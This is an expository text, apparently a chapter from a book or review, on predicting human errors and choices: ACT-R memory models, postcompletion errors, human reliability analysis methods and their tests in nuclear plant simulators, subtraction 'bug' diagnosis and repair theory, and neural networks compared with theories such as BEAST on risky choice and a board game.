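$$P(\text{recall}) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(A_i-\tau)/s}}.$$

Suppose a plant operator hears a valve number once, doesn't repeat it, and gets no help from the context. The tutorial notes use $\tau=-2$, $s=0.5$ and $d=0.5$. The activation after $t$ seconds is then $-0.5\ln t$, and the formula simplifies to $1/(1+t/54.6)$.

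| Time since hearing the number | Activation | Chance of recall |
|---|---|---|
| 10 seconds | −1.15 | 85% |
| 55 seconds | −2.00 | 50% |
| 5 minutes | −2.85 | 15% |

If he repeats the number to himself after four minutes, his chance of recalling it at five minutes rises from 15% to 66%.

Failed recall can explain why people leave things out. To explain why they do the wrong thing, ACT-R uses partial matching. The model can retrieve a chunk that doesn't quite fit its request, but subtracts a penalty from that chunk's activation. If $M_i$ is the activation after any penalty, the chance of retrieving chunk $i$ is approximately

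$$P(i) = \frac{e^{M_i/(\sqrt{2}\,s)}}{\sum_j e^{M_j/(\sqrt{2}\,s)}}.$$

Suppose a door code changed last week. The new code has an activation of 1.0. The old code has 2.0 after years of use, but loses 1.5 because it doesn't match the request for the current code. With $s=0.5$, the model retrieves the old code 33% of the time.

This formula has the same form as softmax choice, but it uses activation instead of value. The activation of the old code doesn't depend on how much trouble using that code will cause, so a serious error can be more common than a harmless one.

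Lebiere, Anderson and Reder (1994) used failed recall and partial matching to model people solving simple algebra problems while remembering a string of digits. Once they added noise, the model produced a pattern of errors similar to people's. Anderson and Matessa (1997), in *A Production System Theory of Serial Memory*, applied the same ideas to recalling lists. Their model stores each item with its position in a group, and each group with its position in the list. Partial matching should therefore make people confuse items from similar positions more often than items from very different ones. The model thus predicts which wrong item people will recall, as well as how many errors they will make.

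Matching people's overall error rate is weaker evidence, because a modeler can often match it by adjusting the noise or the threshold. *Understanding ACT-R* (2013), a tutorial on the mathematics, reports that important definitions change from one publication to the next, sometimes without acknowledgment. A prediction from ACT-R therefore depends on which version and settings the modeler chose.

### Forgetting the last step

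Leaving a card in a cash machine is a postcompletion error, in which someone forgets a step that remains after achieving their main goal. Byrne and Bovair (1997), in *A Working-Memory Model of a Common Procedural Error*, explained it by the limits of working memory, which holds the information a person is currently using. In their model, an active goal helps keep its steps in mind. When the customer has the cash, the goal is complete and this support ends. If working memory is busy with something else, the customer may then forget to take the card.

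Goal-based prediction would miss this error, since the customer wants the card back and retrieving it takes almost no effort. Ignorance doesn't explain it either, because the same customer usually remembers the card.

Byrne and Bovair tested the account with a computer game in which people fired a spaceship's weapon and had one more step to do after destroying the target. An extra memory task made people forget this step more often, especially if they had low working-memory capacity. *Human Error as an Emergent Property of Action Selection and Task Place-Holding*, which describes a later simulation, puts this interaction between load and capacity at 45%.

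Erik Altmann and Gregory Trafton's theory of memory for goals attributes such errors to goals losing activation over time, as in ACT-R. After an interruption, a person resumes whichever goal is most active, and cues such as a blinking light can reactivate the right one. An interruption just before the last step should therefore be especially harmful, and experiments have confirmed this.

The evidence on the length of the interruption is less clear. One experiment found no reliable difference between interruptions of 15 and 45 seconds, although the trend was in the predicted direction. With the settings above, the chance of recalling an unrehearsed item would fall from 78% to 55% between those two times. People may rehearse the step during the interruption, or the experiment may have been too small to detect the drop. Interruptions also increased some, but not all, other procedural errors.

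The later simulation combined decay, rehearsal and activation from related information. It reproduced the result from Byrne and Bovair's game. It also reproduced a 30% effect of interruptions on postcompletion errors in a stock-trading task, and smaller effects on repeated steps (5%) and skipped steps (3%). Explaining several tasks with one mechanism is better evidence than fitting a new model to each, though the simulation reproduced results researchers already had.

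A designer can make the basic prediction without running a simulation. They can read through a procedure, look for a step left over after the main goal, and expect people to forget it. Many cash machines now have customers swipe their card instead of inserting it, which removes the leftover step of taking the card back. The designer only needs to know a fact about human memory, which is consistent with the weak version of the thesis.

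### Tables of error rates

Engineers developed human reliability analysis in the 1960s to include people in calculations of accident risk. Simon French, who reviewed the field, writes that the early methods treated a person like any other component that could fail. According to HPOG's *Human reliability analysis*, a guide for the oil and gas industry, the methods are based on two principles: every task has some chance of failure even in the best conditions, and worse conditions raise that chance.

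The Technique for Human Error Rate Prediction (THERP), which the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) published as a handbook in 1983, breaks a job into small actions such as choosing a switch or responding to an alarm. The analyst looks up a nominal error probability for each action, adjusts it for conditions such as stress, and combines the results.

Errors may not be independent, because someone who misreads one gauge may be confused about the whole situation. If the second action has a nominal error probability of $N$, THERP gives its probability after an initial error as

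$$\frac{1+6N}{7}\ \text{ for moderate dependence}, \qquad \frac{1+N}{2}\ \text{ for high dependence}.$$

If two actions each fail 1% of the time, the chance of both failing is 0.01% if they are independent, 0.15% with moderate dependence and 0.5% with high dependence. The analyst's choice of dependence level can therefore change the estimate fiftyfold.

The Human Error Assessment and Reduction Technique (HEART) is quicker. It has nine general types of task, each with a nominal error probability, and 38 conditions that make errors more likely. The formula is

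$$P(\text{error}) = N \prod_j \big[(E_j-1)\,p_j+1\big],$$

where $E_j$ is the largest multiplier for condition $j$ and $p_j$, from 0 to 1, is the analyst's judgment of how far the condition applies. If the result is above 1, the analyst uses 1.

Suppose an operator has to switch a cooling system to a backup pump by following a procedure, which has a nominal error probability of 0.003. He is short of time, with a maximum multiplier of 11, and a phone keeps ringing, with a maximum of 4. An analyst who sets the proportions at 0.4 and 0.5 gets

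$$0.003 \times (10\times 0.4+1) \times (3\times 0.5+1) = 0.0375.$$

The operator therefore has about a 4% chance of error. The calculation does not predict whether he will start the wrong pump or forget to open a valve. The result also depends heavily on the analyst's judgment. Changing the proportion for time pressure from 0.2 to 0.6 raises the chance of error from 2.3% to 5.3%, and HEART has no scale for choosing between the two proportions.

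Bell and Williams (2016), in *Consolidation of the HEART Human Reliability Assessment Principles*, checked the multipliers against later research. They searched about 25,000 papers, abstracts and other sources and found 180 papers with suitable error data. They kept 32 of the 38 conditions unchanged, revised six and added two. Williams created HEART, so this was not an independent review.

| Condition | Largest multiplier |
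|---|---|
| Unfamiliar task | 17 |
| Shortage of time | 11 |
| Distraction or interruption | 4 |
| Worst time of day, compared with the best | 2.4 |
| Boredom | 1.4 |
| Each 24 hours without sleep | 1.2 |

Bell and Williams were a little surprised that distraction had such a small effect. A multiplier for a whole task may not show how much timing matters, since an interruption just before a leftover step is worse than an earlier one.

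The Cognitive Reliability and Error Analysis Method (CREAM) is closer to the psychological models. The analyst decides whether a person is likely to fail at observing, interpreting, planning or acting, chooses a specific type of failure, and multiplies its nominal probability by factors that depend on the conditions. But these choices often make little difference. Four of the five types of failure in acting have the same nominal probability, 0.003, and more than half of the multipliers equal 1.

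### Testing the estimates in simulators

*The International HRA Empirical Study* (2014), an NRC report, compared such estimates with the performance of 14 crews of licensed operators in a Norwegian nuclear plant simulator. Thirteen teams of analysts, who had not seen the results, predicted how the crews would do. The crews faced two kinds of accident, each in a simple and a complex version.

In one accident, a tube burst inside a steam generator, and the crews had to identify the damaged generator and isolate it. When the instruments that normally show the radiation leak also failed, 7 of the 14 crews didn't finish in time. For this kind of accident, the teams' estimates of the chance of failure on a single task differed by up to a factor of 100, even after the researchers dropped the highest and lowest estimates. No method consistently overestimated or underestimated the chance of failure.

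As a group, the estimates ranked the hardest tasks correctly, but many were too low. One team assumed that crews following the emergency procedures would understand what was happening. It gave a 2.5% chance of failure for a task that every crew failed. Other teams noticed what would make a task hard but barely raised their estimates.

The second accident tested THERP's treatment of dependence. The crews lost the normal water supply to the steam generators and had to start an emergency method of cooling before the generators dried out. Two of the three water-level readings were wrong, and many crews were too absorbed in the procedure for restoring the water to notice. Seven of the ten crews with usable data missed the deadline, but all seven started the cooling before the reactor core was damaged. Most teams had expected crews that missed the deadline to be much more likely to also fail to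 prevent core damage. THERP's dependence rules consider things like whether the same crew does both actions, but by the second action the situation had changed and the crews had new information.

With only 14 crews, the study couldn't test low error rates well. If no crew fails a task, the true failure rate could plausibly be anywhere from 0.01% to 13%, so almost any estimate for an easy task would fit the results.

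In *The U.S. HRA Empirical Study* (Forester, Liao and colleagues, 2016), nine teams of analysts predicted how four crews would perform in an American plant's simulator. Two or three teams used each method, which let the researchers separate differences between methods from differences between analysts. Unlike in the first study, the analysts could visit the plant and interview its trainers. Their estimates also varied less, perhaps because of the visits or because some analysts had taken part before.

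But similar totals often came from different reasoning. Two teams using the same method both noticed that a misleading water-flow reading might confuse the crew. One team counted this as complexity, which has a maximum multiplier of 5, and the other counted it as a problem with the controls and displays, which has a maximum of 50. In another task, the crews had about eight minutes to protect a pump's seals from overheating, and none succeeded. The NRC report notes that, with one method, an analyst who expected the crew to need seven minutes would get a 1% chance of failure, while one who expected nine would get 100%.

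### Which error, and how often

The psychological models can predict that someone will enter last year's door code or leave a bank card in the cash machine. They work best when the task is short and the modeler knows the steps. An accident that lasts an hour and involves a whole crew is much harder to model step by step. Skilled people also rarely make errors on simple tasks, so researchers have to add interruptions or extra things to remember to get enough errors to study. The error rates in those experiments may not apply to ordinary work.

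The reliability methods give an error rate for almost any job, but usually a rough one that doesn't show what the error will be. MERMOS, a method from the French electricity company EDF, is an exception. Its analysts write short accounts of how the situation, the crew and the task could combine to cause a failure. In the international study, these accounts matched what happened in the simulator fairly well, particularly for the harder tasks. MERMOS's probabilities did not rank the tasks as well, and they differed too little between easy and hard tasks.

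The American study found a similar gap. One team mapped the decisions a crew would face at each point in the procedures and gave a richer account of possible failures than another team using the same method. But its probabilities barely distinguished easy tasks from hard ones, while the other team ranked all but the hardest task correctly. Detailed analysis of the crews' thinking was more helpful for predicting how they would fail than how often. Ignoring their thinking also led to bad estimates, as when the team in the first study assumed that crews would understand the situation.

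The NRC and the Electric Power Research Institute, an industry research body, developed the Integrated Human Event Analysis System (IDHEAS) partly to make analysts' results more consistent. In the version for assessing specific events, the analyst considers whether a crew could fail to detect information, understand it, decide what to do, act or coordinate with other teams. The method combines the chance of such a failure, $P_c$, with the chance of running out of time, $P_t$:

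$$P(\text{error}) = 1-(1-P_c)(1-P_t).$$

If $P_c$ is 2% and $P_t$ is 5%, the total is about 7%. If a second analyst thinks the job will take longer and puts $P_t$ at 50%, the total rises to 51%, even though the two analysts agree about how the crew thinks.

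## Can wrong arithmetic answers be predicted from faulty procedures?

Reliability methods estimate how often people err but rarely predict which error they will make. In school arithmetic, researchers can sometimes predict the exact wrong answer. For example, the correct answer to 305 − 167 is 138. Goal-based prediction doesn't favor any particular wrong answer, and softmax choice makes all wrong answers equally likely if they are equally bad. But a pupil who writes 262 has probably subtracted the smaller digit from the larger in every column, and that rule also predicts the pupil's answers to other problems.

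### Bugs in a correct procedure

In the 1970s, John Seely Brown and Richard Burton built a program called BUGGY on this idea. *Aspects of a Theory for Automated Student Modelling* (Brown, Burton and colleagues, 1977) represents a skill as a network of smaller procedures, such as finding the difference between two digits or borrowing from the next column. A bug is a small change to the correct network, such as a missing or altered step.

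Whenever a column added up to ten or more, one pupil wrote down the 1 that he should have carried and ignored the other digit. His teacher thought his arithmetic errors were random. When a word problem required him to add 2,975 and 1,828, he set up the sum correctly but answered 3,191 instead of 4,803. The teacher saw only the answer and concluded that he had trouble with word problems too. The same mistake appeared in his multiplication, which also involves carrying.

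Brown and VanLehn (1980), in *Repair Theory*, define 89 subtraction bugs. Here is how five of them apply to 305 − 167.

| Bug | What the pupil does | Answer |
|---|---|---|
| Smaller-From-Larger | Takes the smaller digit from the larger in each column | 262 |
| Zero-Instead-of-Borrow | Writes 0 in any column that needs a borrow | 200 |
| Borrow-From-Zero | Changes the 0 to 9 but takes nothing from the 3 | 238 |
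| Stops-Borrow-At-Zero | Adds ten to the 5 but takes nothing from the columns to its left | 148 |
| Borrow-Across-Zero | Skips the 0 and borrows from the 3 | 48 |

To get 48, the pupil reduces the 3 to 2 and works out 15 − 7 = 8 in the units column. The tens column still has a 0 on top, so the pupil borrows again, reduces the 2 to 1 and works out 10 − 6 = 4. The hundreds column is then 1 − 1 = 0.

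A teacher who knows only that a pupil can't borrow across a zero can predict which problems the pupil will get wrong. *Felicity Conditions for Human Skill Acquisition* (VanLehn, 1983) gives the example of a pupil who should miss 305 − 117 but get 315 − 117 right. The faulty procedure also predicts the pupil's wrong answer, 98.

One answer is rarely enough to identify a bug. A pupil who skips zeros when borrowing gets 48 for 305 − 167, and so does a pupil who always borrows from the leftmost digit. But on 365 − 109, the first pupil gets the correct answer, 256, while the second gets 166. Burton's later program, DEBUGGY, compares a pupil's answers on a whole test, usually of 20 problems, with the answers that known bugs would produce. It also tests combinations of bugs, because pupils often have several at once, and allows for some careless slips.

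### How many pupils have bugs?

VanLehn reports DEBUGGY's results on 1,147 subtraction tests.

| Diagnosis | Tests | Share |
|---|---|---|
| No errors | 112 | 10% |
| Slips only | 239 | 21% |
| One or more consistent bugs | 375 | 33% |
| No diagnosis | 421 | 37% |

The program found consistent bugs in just under half of the tests that contained more than a few slips. According to VanLehn, it failed on the others mainly because pupils made too many slips. Some pupils also changed bugs partway through a test. A few seemed to give up and switch to a quick wrong method, or to copy from a neighbor.

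People could diagnose more of the tests by hand than the program could. In one group of 134, the program failed on 44 and the human analysis on only 11. These were pairs of tests with matching problems, which made it easier to tell a slip from a bug. But VanLehn points out that his hope of finding bugs that supported his theory could have biased his analysis, while the program had no such bias.

These diagnoses explain answers the researchers already had. Matching a whole test by luck is unlikely, but a program that can combine about a hundred bugs has many chances to match the answers. Predicting a pupil's answers on a new test is harder, because the pupil may not keep the same bug.

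### Getting stuck and carrying on

A catalogue of bugs doesn't explain why pupils make these errors and not others. Brown and VanLehn call their own catalogue an "extensional, ad hoc theory". They developed repair theory to derive the bugs from a smaller number of causes.

A pupil who hasn't learned part of a procedure may reach an impasse, a step they can't carry out, such as taking 1 from 0. Where a computer program would usually stop, a pupil tends to improvise a repair, perhaps by skipping the step, doing it in a different column or returning to an earlier choice. The theory assumes that the available repairs depend on the impasse, not on why the pupil's procedure is incomplete. Two gaps in a pupil's knowledge can then produce six different responses to 305 − 167.

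| What the pupil hasn't learned | Repair | Answer |
|---|---|---|
| How to borrow | Swap the two digits | 262 |
| How to borrow | Reason that taking 7 from 5 leaves nothing | 200 |
| How to borrow | Give up on the problem | None |
| How to borrow from zero | Skip taking 1 from the 0 | 148 |
| How to borrow from zero | Take 1 from the next digit to the left | 48 |
| How to borrow from zero | Go back and swap the units digits | 142 |

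Brown and VanLehn wrote correct subtraction as 12 rules so that they could generate bugs systematically. Their program deleted a rule, ran the remaining rules until it reached an impasse, and tried every repair. It rejected repairs that immediately produced something a pupil would recognize as wrong, such as a blank in the middle of the answer. It also blocked some deletions, such as those that would leave a pupil knowing how to borrow from zero but not from other digits, which is unlikely.

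The program produced 33 procedures. When the researchers first tested it in September 1979, 16 of these were known bugs, and by December 21 were. Another ten were bugs nobody had yet observed, such as adding the digits in a column that needs a borrow. One procedure was correct. The last borrowed correctly but worked out only the units column. The researchers call this a star bug, a procedure so absurd that experts think no pupil would use it.

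Those 21 bugs were less than a quarter of the 89 the researchers had catalogued. Adding nine conditions that trigger an impasse, such as a 1 as the top digit, could raise the number from 21 to 43. But the researchers had chosen those conditions to fit the data, and with them the program produced about 180 procedures, many of which might be absurd. They left the conditions out of the theory because a theory they could adjust to fit any errors would predict very little.

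### Bugs from textbooks

Deleting rules from a correct procedure only roughly imitates how pupils end up with incomplete ones. VanLehn's later model, Sierra, starts from the lessons instead. VanLehn (1985) argues in *Arithmetic Procedures are Induced from Examples* that pupils learn these procedures mostly by generalizing from worked examples rather than by understanding the teacher's explanation. If so, some bugs should come from examples that don't rule out a wrong generalization.

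Some pupils always borrow from the leftmost digit, an error they seem to learn from ambiguous examples. Every subtraction curriculum VanLehn knew of introduced borrowing with two-column problems. In 65 − 19, the digit to reduce is both the leftmost one and the one next to the units, so a pupil can't tell from such examples which of the two to borrow from in longer problems. Six of the 375 tests with consistent bugs showed this error.

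The explanation is incomplete, because the digit to reduce is also always in the tens column. A pupil could conclude that borrowing always means taking 1 from the tens, even when the tens column is the one that needs the borrow. VanLehn had never seen a pupil do this and classified it as a star bug. The theory therefore has to explain why pupils make one unjustified generalization rather than another that fits the examples equally well.

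Sierra learned from three textbook lesson sequences and then took a subtraction test, trying different repairs at each impasse. It produced 893 completed tests. DEBUGGY's library of 103 bugs could explain hardly any of these, so VanLehn added 44 more. When he reanalyzed the pupils' tests with the larger library, he found six of the new bugs. Two of them appeared seven times each, although three analysts had already searched the data thoroughly and were confident that they had missed few if any bugs. He did not find the other 38, some of which he considered absurd.

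One of the six, called Only-Do-Units, appeared once. It sounds like the star bug from 1980, though the pupil may not have combined it with perfect borrowing, the combination that made the 1980 procedure seem so absurd. Both theories rely partly on experts' opinions about what no pupil would do, and experts could easily dismiss as impossible an error that appears only once in 1,147 tests.

### The next day's answers

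If pupils improvise when they get stuck, they might improvise differently the next time. Repair theory predicts that a pupil who answers 148 one day may answer 48 the next, because both answers come from not knowing how to borrow from zero. Brown and VanLehn call this change bug migration, and predicted it before finding it in the data. The theory also predicts that the pupil will not switch to a bug with an unrelated cause. VanLehn reports in *Acquiring Procedural Skills From Lesson Sequences* that a 1982 study confirmed many of the theory's predictions, including bug migration.

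The best data on stability come from 67 third-grade pupils who took matching tests on consecutive days, with no lessons on subtraction in between.

| Pattern over the two days | Pupils |
|---|---|
| No errors on either test | 3 |
| Correct procedure, with slips | 32 |
| Same bugs on both days, apart from slips | 3 |
| Same impasses, but different repairs | 12 |
| Impasses that appeared or disappeared | 13 |
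| No diagnosis | 4 |

Only three pupils had a stable set of bugs that accounted for everything except slips. Some of the 25 in the next two groups also kept one or more bugs, so part of their work was predictable. Repair theory explains the 12 pupils who changed repairs, but not the 13 whose impasses came and went, since their underlying knowledge should not have changed overnight.

A predictor would therefore do better to give probabilities to several wrong answers than to bet on yesterday's bug. Brown and VanLehn suggest estimating how common a bug is by multiplying the probability of the impasse by the probability of the repair:

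$$P(\text{bug}) = P(\text{impasse}) \times P(\text{repair}).$$

If 20% of pupils can't borrow from zero and 30% of repairs consist of skipping the step, about 6% of pupils (20% × 30%) should answer 148 for this reason. The researchers noticed that skipping a step, swapping digits and moving to the left were the most common repairs at many impasses, which fits this formula. But they had reliable frequencies for only about a dozen bugs, and bugs that involve no repair or several repairs need a more complicated calculation.

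### Predicting only whether the answer is right

Tutoring software often uses knowledge tracing, which predicts whether a pupil's next answer will be right without predicting what a wrong answer will be. The Bayesian version estimates the probability $P(L)$ that the pupil has learned a skill. If $s$ is the chance of a slip by a pupil who has learned it and $g$ is the chance of a lucky guess by one who hasn't, then

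$$P(\text{correct}) = P(L)(1-s) + \big(1-P(L)\big)g.$$

After a wrong answer, Bayes' rule gives

$$P(L \mid \text{wrong}) = \frac{P(L)\,s}{P(L)\,s + \big(1-P(L)\big)(1-g)}.$$

The method then allows for some chance that the pupil learned the skill from that problem.

Suppose $P(L)$ is 0.5, $s$ is 0.1, $g$ is 0.2 and the chance of learning is 0.1. The pupil has a 55% chance of getting 305 − 167 right. After a wrong answer, $P(L)$ falls to 0.11, then rises to 0.20 once the chance of learning is included, and the pupil has a 34% chance of getting the next problem right. The calculation is the same whether the pupil wrote 262, 48 or 137, although 137 looks like a slip and the other two suggest bugs.

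Neural knowledge tracing replaces these formulas with a network trained on many pupils' records. The network can learn more complicated patterns, such as which skills pupils tend to learn together, but in its usual form it still predicts only whether a pupil's answer will be right or wrong.

A statistical model could instead learn which wrong answers pupils give. It might predict the common bugs well without any theory of subtraction, but it would predict rare ones poorly. The 375 tests with consistent bugs contained 134 different sets of bugs, and 99 of these sets appeared only once. A model that only counted past answers would have no earlier example of such a set. Running a faulty procedure gives a predicted answer to every subtraction problem, including ones no pupil has tried.

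### Are bugs worth diagnosing?

Building a bug library takes a lot of work. Researchers analyzed thousands of tests to compile the list of subtraction bugs, and each new skill needs its own. Other studies found 68 bugs in adding fractions and 57 in adding and subtracting signed numbers.

A tutoring program can also respond to errors without a model of the faulty procedure. Ohlsson (2015) describes constraint-based tutors, which store rules that any correct solution must satisfy. In subtraction, one such rule might be that a pupil who adds ten to a column must reduce the number to its left by one. A pupil who answers 148 and one who answers 248 have both broken this rule, and the tutor can point this out without identifying which bug either has.

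Bugs are also unstable, which is another reason to doubt that diagnosing them helps much with teaching. A pupil who answered 148 may already be answering 48 by the time a lesson addresses the first bug. According to repair theory, both answers come from not knowing how to borrow from zero, which suggests teaching that step. A teacher could choose the same lesson, which is close to ordinary reteaching, just by noticing which problems the pupil got wrong. The exact bug matters more when it reveals a wrong generalization, such as always borrowing from the leftmost digit, because more two-column examples would not correct it.

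### Different procedures, same digits

Even a bug that predicts every digit may not describe how the pupil thinks. VanLehn calls bugs a notation for errors, not an explanation of them. He shows that pupils could borrow across several zeros in at least two ways that leave the same marks on the page in the same order. In one, the pupil treats borrowing from a zero as a new borrowing problem, starts the same procedure again one column to the left, and later returns to where they left off. In the other, the pupil moves left, adding ten to each zero until reaching a nonzero digit, then works back to the right, subtracting one from each column.

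VanLehn prefers the first procedure because, under his theory of learning, pupils can learn at most one new choice between alternatives per lesson, and the second procedure requires two. The pupils' written work fits either procedure, so his argument depends on how teachers divide up their lessons. A program that predicts the digits can run whichever procedure is easier to write.

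## Do neural networks predict human choices better than theories of thinking?

Someone who knows a pupil's faulty subtraction procedure can predict the pupil's answer to any subtraction problem, but finding the procedure takes a theory of subtraction. A neural network needs a large record of what people did, but no theory. Researchers have compared the two approaches on choices between gambles and on a simple board game. Theories tend to predict better when the record is small and networks when it is large, as long as the new choices come from similar people in a similar setting.

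### Choosing between gambles

In a typical experiment on risky choice, a person picks one of two gambles. *Cognitive Model Priors for Predicting Human Decisions* (Bourgin, Peterson and colleagues, 2019) gives the example of a choice between a sure \$0 and an even chance of winning or losing \$100. Both pay the same on average, but most people choose the sure \$0. The predictor must estimate the share of people who will choose each gamble.

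Preferring safety isn't a mistake, but some choices clearly are. Thomas, Straub and colleagues (2024), in *Modelling dataset bias in machine-learned theories of economic decision-making*, describe this pair:

| Gamble | \$12 | \$14 | \$90 | \$96 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 5% | 5% | | 90% |
| B | 10% | | 5% | 85% |

For any amount, A gives at least as good a chance as B of winning at least that much. Economists say that A dominates B, and anyone who wants more money should choose A.

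The best-known theory of risky choice is prospect theory, which Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky published in 1979. It values a gamble with payoffs $x_i$ and probabilities $p_i$ at

$$V = \sum_i \pi(p_i)\,v(x_i),$$

where $v$ is the subjective value of a payoff and $\pi$ adjusts its probability. Losses can count for more than equal gains, and small probabilities for more than they should.

A newer theory, Best Estimate and Sampling Tools (BEAST), is a process model, which means that it specifies the mental steps leading to a choice as well as the choice. In BEAST, a person estimates each gamble's average payoff and also imagines some outcomes. The person prefers A if

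$$[BEV_A - BEV_B] + [ST_A - ST_B] + e > 0.$$

$BEV$ is the estimated average payoff, $ST$ is the result of the imagined outcomes, and $e$ is random error. People may imagine outcomes in a biased way, for example by expecting the worst, treating every payoff as equally likely, or noticing only whether they win or lose. They also tend to avoid the gamble they are more likely to regret.

These biases can produce particular mistakes. In the pair above, A's average payoff is 40 cents higher than B's. But someone who treats each gamble's three payoffs as equally likely would value A at about \$41 and B at \$66, and so lean toward B.

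### When data are scarce

In a 2015 prediction competition, entrants had fewer than 100 problems to learn from. Bourgin and colleagues compare models on the competition's test problems by mean squared error, the average squared difference between the predicted and actual shares. The last column shows the square root of this, a typical error in percentage points.

| Model | Mean squared error | Typical error |
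|---|---|---|
| Neural network given only the gambles | 0.0739 | 27 points |
| BEAST | 0.0099 | 10 points |
| Competition winner, a modified BEAST | 0.0088 | 9 points |
| Machine-learning ensemble using BEAST's parts and predictions | 0.0070 | 8 points |
| Neural network pretrained on BEAST | 0.0053 | 7 points |

To build the last model, Bourgin and colleagues generated about 100,000 new problems and calculated BEAST's prediction for each. They trained a network to reproduce those predictions, then trained it further on the small set of real choices. The network therefore started with BEAST's predictions and adjusted them where people chose differently.

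A second competition, in 2018, gave similar results. *Predicting human decisions with behavioral theories and machine learning* (Plonsky, Apel and colleagues, 2019) describes the 20 entries. Each model's score is the number of people a researcher would have to observe before their average choice predicted the next person's choice better than the model does. The winner combined BEAST with machine learning and scored about 24. A purely psychological model based on BEAST came second with 23, a difference too small to be reliable. The only entry that used no behavioral theory came 16th, with 15.

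Combining a theory with machine learning predicts choices well only if the theory is good. On problems where people got no feedback about their earlier choices, BEAST alone scored about 15 people, while the best version of prospect theory scored 7. Adding machine learning raised these scores only to 17 and 8.

### When data are plentiful

Bourgin's team then collected 242,879 choices that online workers made on 13,006 problems. They trained networks on different amounts of this data, with and without pretraining on BEAST. The table shows how much pretraining reduced the mean squared error.

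| Share of the training data used | Reduction in error |
|---|---|
| 1% | 0.023 |
| 25% | 0.0009 |
| 50% | 0.0003 |
| 75% | 0.0002 |
| 100% | 0.00002 |

With 4% of the data, the pretrained network was slightly more accurate than a random forest trained on all of it. With all the data, the networks with and without pretraining both had an error of about 0.0095. Some of that error is sampling noise, because only about 16 people answered each problem. The two networks may have had similar errors partly because this noise kept both from predicting the measured choices much more accurately.

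A network's accurate predictions don't show what it has learned. In *Using large-scale experiments and machine learning to discover theories of human decision-making*, Peterson, Bourgin and colleagues (2021) used 9,831 of these choices between gambles to find out which assumptions limit a theory's accuracy. They built a series of networks, each structured like a type of theory. One had to multiply probabilities by subjective values, as expected utility theory does, but there was no restriction on the values it could learn. Others had fewer restrictions. Accuracy here is the share of problems in which the model predicts which gamble most people will choose.

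| What the network may learn | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Subjective values of payoffs (expected utility) | 81.4% |
| Subjective values and subjective probabilities (prospect theory) | 82.3% |
| Anything, including how one gamble affects the value of the other | 84.8% |

Given enough data, the learned versions of expected utility and prospect theory predicted choices better than every formula theorists had proposed for them. They also looked much like those formulas, which suggests the theorists had found roughly the right shapes.

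The biggest gain came from letting the value of one gamble depend on the other. Peterson and colleagues call this context dependence, and traced most of it to the payoffs. The subjective value of \$20 may depend on what else a person could win or lose. BEAST also allows one gamble to affect the other. It was more accurate than the unrestricted network with little data, but the network overtook it as the data grew.

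The team then built a simpler model that chooses between two value functions and two probability functions based on both gambles. One value function treats gains and losses alike, and the other gives losses more weight. The model also predicts a fixed rate of mistakes whenever one gamble is better than the other in every outcome. It correctly predicted the majority's choice in 84.2% of problems, almost as often as the unrestricted network, and needed less data. The researchers don't claim to have found the mental steps behind these choices, and say that turning their model into a model of those steps will take human ingenuity.

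### Different people, same gambles

A network may learn habits specific to the people in its data. Thomas and colleagues tested this by comparing the online choices with those from the 2015 competition, which came from university laboratories. They pretrained every network in this table on BEAST. The figures are mean squared errors on test problems.

| Model | Laboratory choices | Online choices |
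|---|---|---|
| BEAST | 0.0098 | 0.0253 |
| Network trained on laboratory choices | 0.0053 | 0.0277 |
| Network trained on online choices | 0.0138 | 0.0100 |
| Network trained on laboratory choices, plus noise | 0.0143 | 0.0153 |

Each network did much worse on the other group. Training on far more problems didn't prevent this. BEAST also did much worse on the online choices, though it predicted them slightly better than the laboratory network did.

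Laboratory participants and online workers differed most when one gamble was clearly better. In 95% of problems with a dominated gamble, between 84% and 100% of laboratory choices went to the better gamble. Online, the range was 62% to 97%. Thomas and colleagues suspected that this was because the online workers were less careful. They adjusted the laboratory network's predictions by assuming that some workers guess at random and the rest choose less consistently than people in the laboratory. In the best fit, 27.6% of workers guessed, and the log-odds of the others' choices were multiplied by 0.62.

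For example, suppose the laboratory network predicts that 95% of people will choose A. Shrinking the log-odds lowers this to 86%, and mixing in the guessers gives

$$0.724 \times 0.86 + 0.276 \times 0.50 \approx 0.76.$$

These two numbers closed more than half the gap between the laboratory network and the online one. Most of the difference between the groups was therefore in how often people err, which is the part added noise can describe.

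This makes the results from 2021 harder to interpret. Dominated gambles were one of the two kinds of problem on which the unrestricted network differed most from expected utility theory, so some of what it learned may be how carelessly online workers answer. Peterson and colleagues replicated their main findings on 1,000 problems with new participants, but new participants who answered just as carelessly would produce the same results.

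A hybrid model may handle such differences better. *Predicting human decisions with behavioural theories and machine learning* (Plonsky, Apel and colleagues, 2025), the later version of the competition paper, tests the 2018 winner, now called BEAST-GB, on two large data sets. BEAST-GB uses BEAST's predictions and components as inputs to a set of decision trees. The paper reports that BEAST-GB predicted choices more accurately than networks trained on extensive data. In new experimental settings, it also did better than a forecast that reused people's choices from another setting.

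### A search model of a board game

Gambles involve a single choice, whereas a player in a board game has to think about what will happen next. In four-in-a-row, two players take turns placing pieces on a board of 4 by 9 squares, and the first to get four in a line wins. Kuperwajs, Schütt and Ma (2023), in *Using deep neural networks as a guide for modeling human planning*, started from a model that van Opheusden and colleagues had developed for this game. It chooses a move as follows:

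1. It ignores some patterns on the board at random, as a player might fail to notice them.
2. It values each position by adding up points for the remaining patterns, such as three pieces in a line with room for a fourth, and for pieces near the center. It then adds some noise.
3. It prunes moves that look much worse than the others and doesn't consider them again.
4. It examines the opponent's replies to the most promising move, updates that move's value, and goes on to whichever line of play now looks best. This is called best-first search.

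Suppose the two best moves look worth 2.3 and 1.8. The model examines the first one and finds a reply that lowers its value to 0.3. The second move now looks better, so the model examines that one next.

The model can make mistakes by overlooking the opponent's three in a line, pruning a good move too early, or stopping its search before it reaches the reply that refutes its plan. Van Opheusden and colleagues fitted the model to players' moves and found that more expert players plan further ahead. In weakened chess engines, search depth was a poor guide to human skill, but those engines had no lapses of attention and didn't evaluate positions as people do.

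### Finding what the model missed

The model had already been tested extensively, but nobody knew how much better a predictor could do. Kuperwajs and colleagues used neural networks to estimate this limit, called the noise ceiling. Their data came from 10.9 million games (82.8 million moves) that 1.2 million people had played against a computer in a mobile app. They trained 25 networks of increasing size on 90% of the games, until making the network larger barely improved its predictions.

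On games held out for testing, the largest network matched 41.7% of moves and the search model matched 34.9%. The network's cross-entropy was also lower, at 1.87 compared with 2.17. Part of this gap may exist because the researchers fitted one set of search model parameters to all players. One set can't easily represent a mixture of players who plan to different depths, while the network can learn the mixture directly.

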